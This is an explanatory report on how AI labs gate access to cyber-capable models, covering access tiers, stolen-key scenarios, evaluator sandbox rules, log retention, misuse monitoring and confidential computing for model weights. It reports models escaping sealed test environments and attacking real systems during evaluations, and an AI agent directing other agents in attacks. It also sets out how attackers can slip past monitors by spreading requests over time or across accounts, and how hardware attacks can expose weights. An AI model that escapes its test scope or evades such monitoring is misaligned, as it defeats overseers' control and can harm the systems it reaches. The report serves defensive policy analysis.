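To get Specialized Access, an organization must show that it has permission to test critical systems and explain what work it can't do in the Red Team tier. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government but doesn't say whether the government can veto an application. Running a power grid isn't enough to qualify, because Anthropic expects Defense Access to be enough for most infrastructure operators.

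An applicant can also fail because of where it operates or whom it serves. Anthropic considers whether someone could divert the model's abilities or force the organization to give them access. A foreign electric utility, for example, could come under pressure from its own government. Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

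Glasswing members moved into the Specialized tier without a new review for current models and kept their old terms for the models they already used. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the longest-standing partners meet the published standard for all their Mythos use.

Every tier requires data retention by default and prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and physical damage. Approval relaxes only the cyber safeguards, so a red team gets no extra help with biology.

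### What happens to a stolen login

Suppose an attacker wants to use Mythos through a bank's red team. If the bank's only control is ordinary multi-factor login, the attacker can send a tester a link to a copy of the login page. The tester types in a password and a six-digit code, and the attacker's software enters both on the real site within seconds. If the account can create API keys, the attacker makes one and uses it from a rented server. The key never expires, so it may keep working after the tester changes the password, and the bank might discover the misuse only from its bill.

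If the bank has the Red Team controls, the fake page doesn't work. A phishing-resistant login uses a physical security key or a passkey. It signs a message tied to the real site's address, so the attacker can't use that signature anywhere else.

The attacker could instead put malware on the tester's computer and copy an API key, or take over a session that is already open. Both are harder on a machine that the bank controls and keeps updated than on a tester's own laptop. Outbound network controls may stop the malware from sending the key out. If the key does get out, it expires within seven days. A thief who took it at a random moment would have an average of three and a half days to use it.

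That is still plenty of time, since a script can send thousands of requests in an afternoon. Malware that stays on the machine can also copy next week's key. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will ban long-lived keys in the Defense tier and require phishing-resistant login. It recommends workload identity federation, in which a program proves which company system it runs on and receives a short-lived pass. This leaves no permanent key to steal, although an attacker who controls the machine can still use its access.

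For the upper tiers, Anthropic's list of required controls calls for replacing keys every seven days, but the set-up steps for its own API console require turning keys off. The seven-day rule may be meant for customers who use other platforms.

Several controls focus more on people than on passwords. With company accounts, the bank can cut off a departing employee by closing one account, whereas a login tied to a personal email address might keep working. Single sign-on puts the bank's logins behind one system, so the bank can cut off a compromised employee everywhere at once. Background checks make it harder for someone to join the team under a false name.

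The user limits reduce the number of logins an attacker can target. If each user had a 1% chance per year of having their login stolen (an invented figure), the chance of at least one theft in a year would be about 22% with 25 users and 53% with 75. With the 1,000 users that the Defense tier allows, at least one theft would be almost certain, so the December changes matter most there.

### Working for customers

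Approval covers security work on a partner's own code and systems, and independent bug bounty research. To use the model for customers, a partner needs separate approval for each service or product.

Anthropic accepts applications for managed services, in which the partner's staff operate the model, review its output and give the customer a finished product such as a report or repaired code. The customer never prompts the model or sees its raw output. A company officer must sign off on the application, and Anthropic aims to decide in about a week.

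Anthropic restricts products more tightly. In early October it was only collecting expressions of interest, but it has since begun accepting applications for defensive tools whose users can't direct the model or see its raw answers. It does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model. Without this rule, one approved security company could resell Mythos to thousands of people Anthropic had never checked. People who use Claude through someone else's coding tool can get verified access, but they have to apply to Anthropic themselves.

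A finished report can still be dangerous, because reports on break-in tests often explain how to exploit a flaw that nobody has fixed yet. Partners that apply to run a managed service must accept six security commitments. Anthropic's public instructions don't list them, so it is unclear whether any covers how customers store these reports.

### Rules for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators run models with reduced safeguards, often thousands of times, on tasks that reward persistence. After several models attacked real systems during such tests, Anthropic asked every organization that tests its unreleased models this way to commit to a set of practices, which it published on 31 August:

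- **Sealed environments.** By default, tests run with no internet access, and the only outside connection is to the model's API.
- **Keys kept outside.** The API keys stay out of the test environment, where the model or an intruder could otherwise find and reuse them.
- **Checks before each run.** The evaluator confirms that the environment is sealed and that the task is solvable, because a model facing an impossible task tends to look for another way through. It also has the model try to escape under close human supervision.
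- **Written scope.** Every prompt lists the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries.
- **Live monitoring.** A monitor that knows the scope follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model breaks the rules, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

Anthropic wants evaluators to state boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet," because a description such as "You do not have internet access" becomes false if someone leaves a connection open. A false description like this may have helped mislead Claude in the earlier incidents.

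These rules address the right failures. Checking the network before each run would probably have caught the open connection behind Anthropic's incidents. It would not have stopped OpenAI's models, which escaped a sealed environment through an unknown flaw, but live monitoring might have. The weakest part is the exception for tests that need the internet. For unreleased models, Anthropic says it will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its scope, but it does not define "reliably".

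One evaluator's mistake can affect several labs. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, Irregular was the outside testing firm involved in incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It would make sense for the labs to agree on common rules so that a firm doesn't have to follow a different set for each client.

Anthropic said in August that it was also developing practices for partners using Mythos 5, which likewise ran without cyber safeguards. It doesn't seem to have published them, which is a notable gap because a partner that lets Mythos attack a copy of its own network could make the same mistakes as an evaluator.

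### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI's trusted-access programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red. Individuals can join only Blue. Organizations in Red get access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, while GPT-6 Cyber requires further approval. Organizations also go through a business identity check, described in OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*.

OpenAI's most useful extra control is that, by default, the GPT-6 Cyber API accepts requests only from network addresses the customer has registered. In the bank example, a thief with a stolen key couldn't use it from a rented server and would have to send requests through the bank's own network. Anthropic doesn't list this control among its conditions, though it would be a sensible addition.

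OpenAI also leaves the relaxed safeguards off until an administrator enables them for particular users or projects. In its coding tool Codex, people who sign in through ChatGPT must then switch them on before making a request. This reduces accidental use but does little to stop a thief who knows the system.

OpenAI tightened its login rules earlier than Anthropic. In the spring, it announced that individuals using its most permissive cyber models would need stronger account security from 1 June. Organizations could instead attest that their single sign-on resisted phishing. OpenAI then required hardware security keys for all individual accounts from 1 September (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). But its public instructions don't mention background checks or company-controlled devices, both of which Anthropic requires for its upper tiers.

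The contract terms in OpenAI's *Mohon Trusted Access for Cyber*, a Malay-language application page with the legal text in English, place unusually heavy financial liability on customers. A customer must immediately report any suspected misuse of its credentials and may not share or sell access without written consent. If someone uses those credentials in breach of the terms and a third party seeks compensation, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, with no cap on its liability. Government bodies that can't legally accept this clause are exempt from it.

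Like Anthropic, OpenAI limits ordinary approval to internal work. Companies that want to serve outsiders have to go through a separate partner programme.

### How much rests on the partner's word

Anthropic's software enforces some of its conditions. In the API console, a workspace stays inactive until its key settings meet the tier's requirements. If a Red Team or Specialized customer exceeds its user limit, all of its workspaces lose the program's access until the number of users is back within the limit. Anthropic can also check an applicant's identity and professional record against documents and public registries.

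Anthropic has much less evidence about background checks, company devices and outbound network controls, because an organization only has to attest that it has them. A bank could attest honestly and then let a contractor use a personal laptop a month later. Anthropic's instructions don't mention inspections or regular renewals, although the deeper reviews for Specialized Access may include more checking. An ISO 27001 certificate involves an outside auditor, but an in-house red team can prove in other ways that it has a security programme, and established testing firms don't need the certificate.

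The main penalty is losing access, and Anthropic treats serving customers without approval as grounds for removal. A security firm whose competitors all have Mythos would take that threat seriously, but Anthropic has to discover the breach first. An applicant who fails can also try again after seven days.

The uncapped liability that OpenAI imposes on customers gives a large company another reason to be careful, but does little to deter a small firm with few assets. Enforcing it also depends on the victim tracing the attack to a particular customer's credentials, which will often be difficult. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that its vetting is "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

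Self-attestation is defensible for Defense Access, where outside audits would exclude most independent researchers and volunteer maintainers. It is harder to defend for the upper tiers, because an organization that tests power grids or payment systems can afford an independent check of its devices and network controls. With at most 25 users in the top tier, that check need not be large.

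## Who keeps records of what partners do, and who may read them?

Anthropic can remove a partner that misuses Mythos, but only if somebody notices the misuse. By default, Anthropic or the cloud company hosting the model keeps every prompt and answer for 30 days. Software searches them for signs of misuse, and a small number of approved people may read what it flags. Since November, some large customers have been able to keep these records themselves. These records would not reveal that someone had copied the weights; detecting that requires a different kind of log.

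### Records of use and records of access to the weights

| | Usage records | Logs of access to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Typical contents | Prompts, answers, the account or key, the time | Who opened which system, when, with whose approval, how much data moved |
| What they can reveal | Jailbreak attempts, stolen logins, forbidden work, distillation | Unapproved access, unusually large transfers |
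| What they miss | Theft of the weights, and what a user does with an answer afterwards | Misuse through the API, and copying that avoids the logged systems |
| Who keeps them | The lab, the host or the partner | The lab for its own systems, each host for its own |

Usage records would not reveal theft of the weights unless the thief had smuggled them out inside the model's answers, which a lab can check for. An access log might show that an engineer had opened the storage system at night without an approved request, but it might not show that a technician had read the weights directly from a machine's memory. On Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic can't see AWS's logs, so AWS would have to detect the theft.

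Much more is public about usage records than about logs of access to the weights, because customers have to agree to the rules for usage records. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists preventing theft of its models as a priority, but the company doesn't appear to have published how long it keeps the access logs, who checks them, or what a host must report. Some secrecy is reasonable, since knowing what sets off an alarm would help a thief avoid it. But an outside auditor could confirm that someone reads the logs without revealing what that person looks for.

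Usage records don't always identify a person. Anthropic lets API customers choose whether to attach an ID for each of their users, and recommends hashing it (replacing it with a code that is hard to reverse). Anthropic can then tell that two requests came from the same person without learning who it was. If a partner sends no IDs, Anthropic may know only which account or API key was used, and the partner has to work out who was using it.

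### Why one request at a time is not enough

Anthropic's classifiers check requests as they arrive, but some attacks are hard to recognize from a single request. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. If the safeguards stop 99% of the variations and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 300 gets through is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The attack is easy to recognize when someone sees the 300 nearly identical prompts together.

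An attacker can also split a job among several accounts or AI agents. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, cites an operation, described in Anthropic's September threat report, that targeted roughly 50 organizations. One AI agent assigned attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes a series of requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack.

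A stolen key causes the same difficulty. Take a water company whose security team has Defense Access. The team sends Claude about 200 requests a day, mostly in office hours and about the company's own software. A thief copies its API key and asks Claude to:

1. explain what a function does when a message is too long
2. write a test that shows whether the flaw is real
3. change the test so that it works on last year's version
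4. write a script that finds which machines on a list run that version.

The team could send any of these requests on a normal day, so a filter that judges each one separately would probably not block it. Together, the requests suggest that someone has found a flaw, proved that it can be exploited and started looking for victims. The week's records might also show that the code belongs to a product the water company doesn't use, and that the requests arrive at three in the morning.

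Weak evidence like this adds up. Suppose each suspicious request is 1.1 times as likely to come from a thief as from the team, and the odds that the key is stolen start at 1 to 10,000. If the requests are independent, the odds after n of them are

1.1ⁿ ÷ 10,000.

One request hardly changes the estimated chance of theft. The chance is still only about 1% after 50 requests, but it is about 58% after 100. The figures are invented, and the calculation ignores the team's own requests, which would partly hide the thief's.

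The same formula shows how a patient attacker benefits when records are deleted. If a dishonest employee sent one such request a day, a 30-day record would hold only 30 of them, and the chance would rise but stay below 0.2%. That employee would also get much less done.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, the day it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention for Mythos-class models on every platform that offers them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models under the rule, which now include Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The rule mainly affected organizations with zero data retention (ZDR), which means nobody stores a customer's prompts or the model's answers after processing. Anthropic already kept conversations from its consumer apps.

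According to Anthropic, its staff can't read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags it as potentially harmful. A tamper-proof log records each access, and the reviewers can't suppress it. This log protects customers against curious employees and is unrelated to access to the weights. Anthropic's systems automatically delete the data after 30 days, unless they have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

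Where the records sit depends on how the customer reaches the model:

| Service | Who stores the records | Who may read flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | Anthropic | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS staff, for the Fable models |
| Google Cloud (Google managed) | Google | Unclear by default, but verified security customers must turn on data sharing with Anthropic |
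| Microsoft Foundry | Probably Anthropic, which runs the service | Probably Anthropic |

The arrangement on Bedrock has changed since June. At launch, AWS told customers that they had to let AWS share their data with Anthropic, which required human review, to use Fable 5. Security analysts at Securosis objected that AWS was no longer a neutral broker, and quoted AWS's warning that the data would leave its security boundary. Anthropic suspended the models three days after launch, and InfoQ (2026) then advised teams that had allowed sharing to restore their old settings.

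AWS has since stopped sharing. According to AWS's *Data retention*, the company keeps Fable prompts and answers inside its own systems for up to 30 days, and its own staff carry out any human review. If a customer has set its account to zero retention and has no exemption, Bedrock rejects its requests to Fable. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

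Anthropic makes a good case for keeping some history. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the company hasn't explained why it chose a 30-day limit. The limit can also hamper investigations. Anthropic discovered the January break-in by Claude Opus 4.6 about seven months later, in transcripts of its own tests. By then, a partner's conversations from January would have been gone unless something had flagged them at the time.

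### Why banks, law firms and health companies objected

Many regulated companies had promised their own clients that no AI company would store their data. If a law firm sends Claude a client's privileged documents and Anthropic keeps them for a month, the firm may have to notify its clients, change contracts and check how Anthropic stores and audits the files. Rules also limit who may see a bank's non-public information or a drug company's safety reports, so a reviewer at Anthropic might not be allowed to read a flagged conversation that contains them.

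Anthropic consulted more than 100 companies about monitoring, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that these companies generally accepted the reason for monitoring and objected mainly to an outsider storing and reading the data. They were large buyers that had chosen to take part, so a small hospital or volunteer software project might have asked for something different.

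Mythos partners also have reason to worry about these records because their prompts may contain confidential code and the answers may describe unrepaired flaws. A central store of such records from hundreds of partners would be valuable even to an attacker who had no access to the weights. Deleting the records after 30 days limits that danger, but many flaws take longer than that to fix.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

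Anthropic announced its answer, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September 2026. A customer that turns on all of its options gets the following arrangement:

1. The prompts and answers go into the customer's own cloud storage. The customer sets the encryption keys and access rules and keeps a log of who opens the files.
2. Automated systems read a rolling window of this traffic. They look for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials.
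3. If they find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or answers.
4. The customer's security staff collect the alert, look up the conversations in their own storage and decide what to do.

According to Pogorelec, Anthropic and the cloud providers keep no copy of the data once it reaches the customer's storage, and their staff can't read it. The companies also can't use it to train models or classifiers. This protects customers, but if a customer discovers a new kind of attack, Anthropic can't use that customer's conversations to improve its filters unless the customer shares them.

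Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage and data transfers, and pay people to read the alerts. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic hasn't disclosed the length of the rolling window, which makes it hard to judge how slowly an attacker would have to work to stay hidden.

Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reported on 24 November that EFS had entered public beta, a trial stage before general release, for eligible customers. It works on Anthropic's own platform, both AWS services and Google Cloud, and Microsoft Foundry is to follow. On Bedrock and the Google-managed service, the cloud company runs the checks and the data stays inside its systems.

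Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with zero data retention for their own internal applications while they waited for EFS. AWS says this exemption runs until 31 December 2026 on Bedrock. Real-time classifiers still check these customers' requests, and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption if it finds misuse. Anthropic had argued in June that such checks were not enough for models this capable, but in September it waived the additional protection for some of its largest customers. While the exemption lasts, a stolen key at one of these customers would be harder to spot.

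### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI had previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts it with Anthropic's 30-day rule, which was still in force for zero-data-retention customers. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), customers can keep their conversations on their own infrastructure. OpenAI is also developing an option to store the conversations itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer controls.

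The main difference from EFS is who receives alerts about a problem. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. OpenAI's staff don't see the conversation even then. A customer that disagrees can appeal by sharing the relevant records. As an exception, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, because US law requires it to report such material.

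Both systems have to decrypt records so that software can check them for misuse. They depend on nobody at the lab or host being able to read the records while this happens, which is hard for outsiders to verify. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on privacy-preserving infrastructure, suggests using special hardware and remote checks of the software to keep the records private. It lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining difficulties. OpenAI planned to start the rollout and publish a technical paper in September, but it doesn't seem to have publicly announced either since.

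### What if the partner is the problem?

Under EFS, an alert about a bank's red team goes to the bank. That works well if an outsider has stolen a key, because the bank wants to stop the thief and can quickly check whether the work is real. The alert is of little use, though, if the person who reads it is running the attack or if an intruder has taken over an administrator's account. Because the bank controls the storage, either attacker might also be able to delete the conversations. Anthropic doesn't appear to have explained whether its systems would detect missing records, or what would happen next.

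Neglect is probably more common than conspiracy. Security teams receive many false alarms, and a busy team may close a Safety Case without opening the conversations. Anthropic's public descriptions of EFS include no deadline for a reply. They also don't make clear whether Anthropic learns that an alert exists, though it may find out through its enforcement systems.

An attack spread across several partners might be even harder to recognize. If each partner's records stay in its own cloud, encrypted with its own keys, software that searches each set separately would find only part of the attack. Anthropic would need to receive the alerts to compare them, but it would not need to read any conversations.

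The lab also gives up some of its ability to investigate. After the unauthorized access to Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic could read the logs and judge how much harm the intruders might have done. If a partner held the only records, Anthropic would need help from that partner, which might be worried about lawsuits.

OpenAI's design handles these cases better, at least on paper, because someone outside the customer learns that there is a problem. On Bedrock, if AWS's systems detect a possible violation, AWS can ask the customer for an explanation and suspend a customer that doesn't reply. Anthropic could combine these ideas by receiving the category, severity and status of every Safety Case, and suspending reduced-safeguard access if a serious case stayed open too long. This would reveal very little about a bank's clients. For the upper tiers, sending alerts to someone outside the red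 team would also make sense.

### The gap on Amazon Bedrock

By default, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program requires people to review the automated flags, and Anthropic says Bedrock doesn't yet support this. AWS staff may already review flagged Fable traffic, but the programme covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet. Bedrock probably doesn't support the programme's review because AWS lists only the Fable models as requiring human review.

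Anthropic plans to solve this by admitting Bedrock customers that use EFS, since their own staff would review the flags. The public beta includes Bedrock, but Anthropic still treats EFS as unavailable there in its instructions for the programme. Until that changes, only Bedrock customers with an exemption from data retention, whose requests leave no record, can join. Customers willing to let AWS keep their records therefore can't get relaxed safeguards on Bedrock.

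## Can weights run on a machine whose owner cannot read them?

Weights can run on a machine whose owner cannot read them, unless the owner is willing to tamper with the hardware. Hardware now on sale can hide a running model's weights from the host's administrators and from hackers who control the host's software, and a well-configured model loses little speed. But in 2025, researchers with physical access to servers defeated several of these protections, and a host always has physical access to its own servers. Google sells a version of Gemini that runs on customers' premises with such protections. Nobody seems to have said publicly whether the copies of Mythos held by cloud companies have them.

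### Why ordinary encryption leaves a gap

A lab can encrypt the weights before storing them or sending them over a network, so that anyone who copies the files gets only scrambled data. But to run the model, a chip has to combine the user's request with the real values of the weights. On an ordinary server, the decrypted weights stay in memory for as long as the model runs, and an administrator with enough privileges can read them.

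Cryptographers have developed ways to calculate with numbers that stay encrypted throughout. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), these methods aren't yet practical for large models. (Pattern Labs is the security company now called Irregular.)

In confidential computing, the processor sets aside a protected area of memory that even the operating system can't read, and turns off the debugging tools normally used to inspect a running program. The hardware also produces an attestation, a signed statement of which code is running there. The lab can then release the decryption key only to code it has approved.

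### From encrypted file to running model

The design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe works roughly like this:

1. The lab encrypts the weights and stores the encrypted file with the host. It keeps the decryption key in a separate key service.
2. The host starts a small program, the loader, in a protected area. The hardware computes a fingerprint of each piece of software as it loads.
3. The loader creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs an attestation containing the fingerprints and the public key.
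4. The key service checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware and that the fingerprints match code the lab has approved.
5. If so, the key service encrypts the decryption key with the loader's public key and sends it over. The host carries this message but can't open it, because only the loader has the private key.
6. The loader decrypts the weights inside the protected area and passes them to the chips that run the model.
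7. Requests go in and answers come out, but the weights stay inside.

The sixth step is the hardest, because large models run on accelerators such as graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate from the main processor. Nvidia's recent GPUs have a protected mode of their own. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that each GPU has an identity key fused into the chip and runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. The GPU needs an Intel or AMD processor with matching protections, and the two encrypt the data they exchange.

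### What the lab still has to trust

The lab no longer has to trust every administrator at the host, but it still has to trust quite a lot:

| Trusted part | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| The makers of the processor and GPU | A design flaw or stolen signing key lets an attacker read protected memory or forge an attestation |
| Firmware and drivers | A flaw turns the debugging tools back on |
| The hypervisor (software that divides a machine among customers), in some designs | An attacker breaks through the walls between customers |
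| The attested code and the libraries it uses | A bug leaks the weights |
| The system that builds this code | An attacker slips malicious code into a program that the lab then approves |
| The key service | Someone changes its rules and obtains the key |
| The encryption itself | A thief who kept the encrypted file decrypts it years later |

Attestation shows which code is running, but it can't show that the code is safe. An attacker could use a bug in the loader to steal the weights, and every fingerprint would still match. The loader should be small enough for people to check thoroughly. The lab and the host can each build it from the same source code and compare the results, so that neither has to trust the other's copy. When the lab finds a flaw in an old version, it has to withdraw its approval, or a thief could run that version to get the key.

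Where the key service runs matters just as much. Running it in the host's cloud is most convenient, but the host could then bypass the rules and decrypt the weights. The lab can run the service on its own machines instead, but that is difficult to engineer. For its two highest security levels, RAND wants the key to stay inside the protected area from the moment it is created. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a machine needs to load the model, which would suit a model as dangerous as Mythos.

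Outsiders can check only part of Nvidia's system, so a lab that relies on these GPUs has to trust Nvidia's claims about much of it. When Gu, Valdez, Ahmed and colleagues examined the system for *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), its only open-source component was a piece of driver software. They had to work out much of the rest from scattered documents, experiments and informed guesses, and they reported several security findings to Nvidia.

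None of this protects other copies. A careless backup at the lab would still give a thief the weights.

### Anthropic's loader

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes its own version of the loader. Most of the software that runs Claude changes often, so Anthropic wanted to leave it outside the protected area. The loader would run on a separate virtual machine and accept only programs that several engineers had reviewed and Anthropic's build system had signed. An engineer who secretly altered the rest of the software could then send requests to the model but couldn't extract the weights.

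The plan also had a large gap. Anthropic wrote that the technology for sharing encrypted memory with accelerators was not yet well established, and that in the meantime it would rely on its compute providers to secure their buildings and hypervisors. This design would protect the weights from many intruders and some of Anthropic's own staff, but much less from the host.

Anthropic called the work early and doesn't appear to have said since whether Claude runs this way. The evidence about Amazon's administrators is somewhat better. AWS promises in its service terms that its staff can't get into its Nitro servers, and an outside firm, NCC Group, reviewed that claim in 2023, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. If the Mythos copies run on such servers, the theft by the host that Habryka describes would probably require tampering with the hardware.

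Anthropic also suggested that the loader might one day reject any request without a signature from a safety classifier. This would be valuable for a withheld model. During the eleven months when contractors had no biological filters, such a loader would have rejected their requests.

### Gemini on a customer's own server

Google has the best-documented product of this kind. In August 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Google was offering Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro through Google Distributed Cloud, which runs Google's services on customers' premises. The hardware supports confidential computing on CPUs and GPUs.

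One version of the service lets Google keep some control over a model running in a customer's building. The customer buys a specific Dell server with two Intel processors and eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, and a Google technician installs the software on site. Gemini runs inside confidential virtual machines, which protect a whole virtual computer rather than a single program. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* lists protecting the weights while they are in use as one purpose of these machines.

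The server also has to stay connected to Google over the internet. If Google's attestation service loses contact with it for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines shut down until the connection returns. Google can therefore probably switch off a copy on a customer's premises, which a lab normally can't do without the customer's help. A customer who had already extracted the weights could still run them elsewhere.

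This version supports only Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model well behind Google's best. Google Cloud also offers Gemini on machines with no outside connection, as does Cirrascale, a cloud company that resells the service. Those machines can't check in over the internet, and it is unclear how else Google controls them.

Other companies have concentrated on hiding customers' prompts. The *Security Model* of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, describes a service that hides prompts and answers from whoever operates the machines. The same hardware can hide weights, since prompts and weights must both be inside the protected area when the model runs. A LessWrong essay, *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, gives a roughly 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such services by mid-2027. No leading lab seems to have documented yet that it serves its strongest model with the weights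 hidden from the host.

### What it costs in speed

The loss of speed is no longer a good reason to avoid confidential computing, at least for models that fit on one server. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same models on the same server with the protections on and off. With them on, a model with 229 billion weights ran about 1.5% slower on four GPUs and about 3% slower on eight. Training slowed by 10–13%, and inference slowed by 30–40% when the software had unsuitable settings.

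With the protections on, the GPUs calculate almost as fast as they do without them, but encrypted communication with the GPUs takes longer. Each instruction from the processor to the GPU took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. In a test program that sent about 181 instructions at every step, the protections made each step take 2.41 times as long. When the program bundled the instructions into one package, that ratio fell to 1.04.

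Faster GPUs can make the loss look worse. If a step normally takes time c and the protections add a fixed delay d, the model loses

d ÷ (c + d)

of its speed. With an invented delay of 1 millisecond, the loss is 10% when c is 9 milliseconds and 25% when c is 3. Measurements in *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) show this pattern. The same unmodified software lost about 10% on one Nvidia GPU and about 26% on the much faster B300.

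Nvidia reports minimal slowdown in its own tests, which fits the better results. But a model as large as Mythos may need several servers, and Asad and Grunseid didn't measure the slowdown in that case. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* says its newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protections to a whole rack of GPUs. The slowdown is harder to predict for a model spread over several racks or over other companies' chips. Asad and Grunseid also measured only speed and assumed the protections were secure.

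### What happens when someone opens the machine

In the autumn of 2025, university researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, on servers they had physical access to. The first two worked only on machines with an older type of memory. TEE.fail, published on 28 October, also worked on newer machines, including those with the latest protections from Intel and AMD. Nvidia's protected mode depends on those processors, and the researchers told SecurityWeek that they had broken its attestation too. Someone who can forge an attestation could trick a key service into sending the decryption key to an unprotected machine.

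The attack is cheap and takes about three minutes, according to an account quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). The attacker also has to control the core of the machine's operating system. This requirement would stop most burglars and many technicians acting alone, but a host controls both the building and the software that runs its servers.

According to SecurityWeek, the Battering RAM researchers thought such attacks might come from rogue cloud employees, data centre technicians or the police. Someone could also tamper with memory parts in the factory or during shipping.

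The chip makers didn't promise a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated that such physical attacks were outside what Intel's protections were meant to stop. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigations, for the same reason. Both companies and the chip designer Arm had responded similarly to Battering RAM, according to The Hacker News (2025).

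The chip makers' position is consistent with their published threat models, which already excluded these attacks. But the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that such protections are supposed to guard against physical access. He is right about model weights, because a lab uses this technology on a host's machines so that it doesn't have to trust the host. The industry aims to make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile, but a cheap attack is worthwhile when the weights cost a fortune to produce.

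RAND's SL4, the level meant to stop ordinary state operations, requires confidential computing that withstands physical attack. These chips don't meet that requirement on their own, so the lab also needs locked cages, cameras and guards that the host's staff can't bypass undetected. If the host provides all of these protections, the lab still has to trust the host.

The problem is worse on a customer's premises, where the customer can tamper with the server in private for months. Google's approved server uses fifth-generation Intel Xeon processors, which Intel lists as affected by TEE.fail. A customer might still be unable to extract Gemini, because Google may have added defences that it doesn't describe. The risk may be acceptable for an older model like Gemini 2.5 Flash, but taking it with Mythos would be reckless.

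### Scattering the weights in memory

*CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) reports that even in Nvidia's protected mode, the weights are not encrypted in the GPU's own memory. The GPU reads them at every step, and decrypting them each time would be too slow. Access rules keep others out, but someone who got past them would find the weights in long, orderly blocks.

CloakLM is a prototype that makes a model's weights harder to copy, using about 300 lines of code and no special hardware. It loads the model's layers in random order, scatters small pieces of each around the GPU's memory, and fills the connection to the GPU with meaningless traffic to slow down anyone copying data through it. In one test, the traffic increased the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

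Jain and colleagues then tried to rebuild models from copies of GPU memory. Without CloakLM, they could rebuild up to 11 gigabytes in about eight hours. With it, they couldn't rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time, because CloakLM moves memory in 2-megabyte pieces, and the 32 pieces in 64 megabytes can go in 32! (about 2.6 × 10³⁵) different orders.

The models ran at their normal speed, but loading took about 9 seconds longer for a model with 8 billion weights and 35 seconds longer for one with 30 billion. At that rate, a model with a trillion weights would take nearly 20 minutes longer to load, unless its machines could share the work.

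But CloakLM assumes that the operating system, hypervisor and drivers of the machine running the model are trustworthy. It is meant to stop attackers outside that software, such as a neighbouring customer or a technician with a probe. Anyone who controls the software can look up where each piece went. CloakLM might hinder a lone technician at AWS, but it wouldn't stop AWS itself.

The evidence is also thin for a model like Mythos. The largest model in the tests had 30 billion weights, and the researchers ran one of their two attacks only in simulation, against a small classifier. They tested existing attacks, not ones designed by someone who had studied CloakLM. Such an attacker might find clues in the pieces instead of trying every order. Jain and colleagues present CloakLM as a way to make theft harder, which seems fair.

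### Sealed hardware for weights

A more ambitious idea is to put the weights in hardware that resists physical tampering. The leaders whom Gekker and colleagues surveyed for their July 2026 agenda ranked confidential computing fourth among the most important priorities in AI security, and a "tamper-proof secure weight module" eighth. The module is only a proposal, and no lab appears to have announced one.

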